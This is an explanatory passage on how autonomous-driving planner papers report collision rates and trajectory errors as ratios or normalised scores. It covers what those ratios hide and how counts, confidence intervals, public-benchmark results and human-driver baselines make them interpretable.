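A ratio also depends on what the events are divided by. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, added a correction step to VAD, the camera-based planner, and tested it on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive. Because they published both the counts and the rates, a reader can check the result in two ways. Treating collisions as independent gives these approximate 95% intervals:

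| Measure | VAD | With correction | Ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions on all routes | 117 | 97 | 0.83 | 0.63 to 1.08 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 8.19 | 5.62 | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.90 |

The drop in total collisions could be due to chance, since the interval for its ratio includes 1, but the drop in collisions per kilometre probably isn't. The corrected planner stalled less often and drove about 17 kilometres instead of 14, which gave it more opportunities to collide. Several collisions can occur on one route, so the true intervals may be wider.

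In a smaller test on 36 routes, Hu and colleagues removed the part of the correction step that rewards progress. Collisions fell from 10 to 2, a ratio of 0.20, which is almost the same as DriveGPT's 0.196. But the car completed only 15 routes, down from 22. They warn that a stalled car may never reach the place where a conflict would occur.

### Why companies publish ratios

Huang and colleagues give only one reason for publishing ratios, which is "to highlight relative performance changes". Naumann and colleagues normalised their metrics to compare how quickly different metrics and manoeuvres improve. This is a reasonable use of ratios, because it puts curves with different units on one graph. A company might also worry that readers would mistake an absolute collision rate in a test for a crash rate on the road, but neither paper mentions this.

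Naumann and colleagues also give the FDE in metres, which the normalised graph leaves out. With 8,192 hours of data, the error was 0.88 metres when the car kept its lane and 1.73 metres when it turned. Readers can't see from the graph that the error was about twice as large in turns, because both curves have a maximum of 1. The main comparison gives ADE and the miss rate only in normalised form.

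Baniodeh and colleagues measure closed-loop performance by the number of failed scenarios but leave out the total number of scenarios. The count helps a reader judge the role of chance, but the reader can't calculate the failure rate without the total.

A normalised metric can be converted back into metres or percentages if the normalising constants are published. *MAP* (2025) describes a planning contest that combines distance error, collision rate and off-road rate in one normalised score. The organisers published a reference value and a range for each: 3.5 metres and 1.0 metre for distance, 2% and 1.5 percentage points for collisions, and 2.5% and 2.5 points for leaving the road. Readers can also use these constants to work out the contest's priorities. Distance has a weight of 0.5 and collisions 0.25, so lowering the collision rate by one percentage point improves the score as much as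 lowering the distance error by 33 centimetres.

### Results on a public dataset

A company that can't release its private test can run its model on a public one. Huang and colleagues did this with Waymo's motion prediction challenge, where they published absolute scores on the test set:

| Model | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate | Soft mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.605 m | 1.221 m | 13.5% | 0.422 |
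| Wayformer, ensemble | 0.545 m | 1.128 m | 12.3% | 0.434 |
| MotionLM, ensemble | 0.551 m | 1.120 m | 10.6% | 0.451 |
| DriveGPT, Waymo data only | 0.528 m | 1.061 m | 12.4% | 0.380 |
| DriveGPT, private data first | 0.524 m | 1.054 m | 12.0% | 0.386 |

DriveGPT has the smallest distance errors in this comparison but the lowest soft mAP, which depends on how well a model ranks its own trajectories. Huang and colleagues explain that DriveGPT calculates a trajectory's probability by multiplying the probabilities of all its actions, so small errors accumulate. If each of 40 probabilities were 5% too high, the product would be seven times too high. The soft mAP gap between DriveGPT and the other models grows with the prediction horizon, which is consistent with this explanation.

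None of the five planning metrics uses the probabilities, so this weakness could not have appeared in the tables even if they had reported absolute values instead of normalised ones. It could matter on the road, where a car has to choose one of its six plans.

The public results don't show the absolute values behind the private ratios. For the Waymo test, Huang and colleagues replaced part of the network with an open-source component and used a model with about 14 million parameters. That model forecast the motion of other road users instead of planning for the ego vehicle, and the published scores don't include off-road or overlap rates.

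### Counts and intervals

For private tests, the simplest information to add to a ratio is the number of test cases and events, which readers can't infer from the size of the training set. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes a private dataset with 70 million training frames but only 100 test scenarios. With 100 scenarios, each one that includes a collision adds one percentage point to the collision rate. Even a model with no collisions in the test could have a true rate of up to 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

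An interval for the difference between two models is even more useful, because it can account for both models being tested on the same cases. One common method, the paired bootstrap, randomly resamples the test cases, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

*From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions* (2026) compares two versions of a planner in 12,146 NAVSIM scenarios. The new version's PDM Score was higher by 0.0004, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.0018 to 0.0028, so its sign is uncertain. Progress rose by 0.0067, while the time-to-collision score fell by 0.0078. A ratio of the two overall scores would have been almost exactly 1 and would have hidden both changes.

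### The human driver as a reference

A score for the recorded human drive shows how much room for improvement remains. Suppose 0.3% of human drives in Cruise's test set register as off-road because of map errors. If the baseline's off-road rate was 2%, DriveGPT's ratio of 0.198 would give it an off-road rate of about 0.4%, close to the human rate. If the baseline's rate was 10%, DriveGPT's would be about 2%, more than six times the human rate.

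*Plan-R1* (2025) includes the replayed human drive as a reference for nuPlan, where scores run from 0 to 100. On one standard set of scenarios, the replay scores 93.53 when the other road users repeat their recorded movements, but 80.32 when simulated drivers react to the ego vehicle. The replay can't respond to the simulated drivers, so a planner that scores 85 in the reactive test is not necessarily a better driver than the human was.

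*When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) uses the human driver as the baseline, dividing planners' average scores by the human average on the same scenes, so that 1 means equal to the human. This ratio has a clearer meaning than a ratio to an arbitrary earlier model, but it can still make a large safety difference look small. If a planner avoids at-fault collisions in 98% of scenes and the human in 99.5%, the ratio of their scores is 0.985, even though the planner has at-fault collisions in four times as many scenes.
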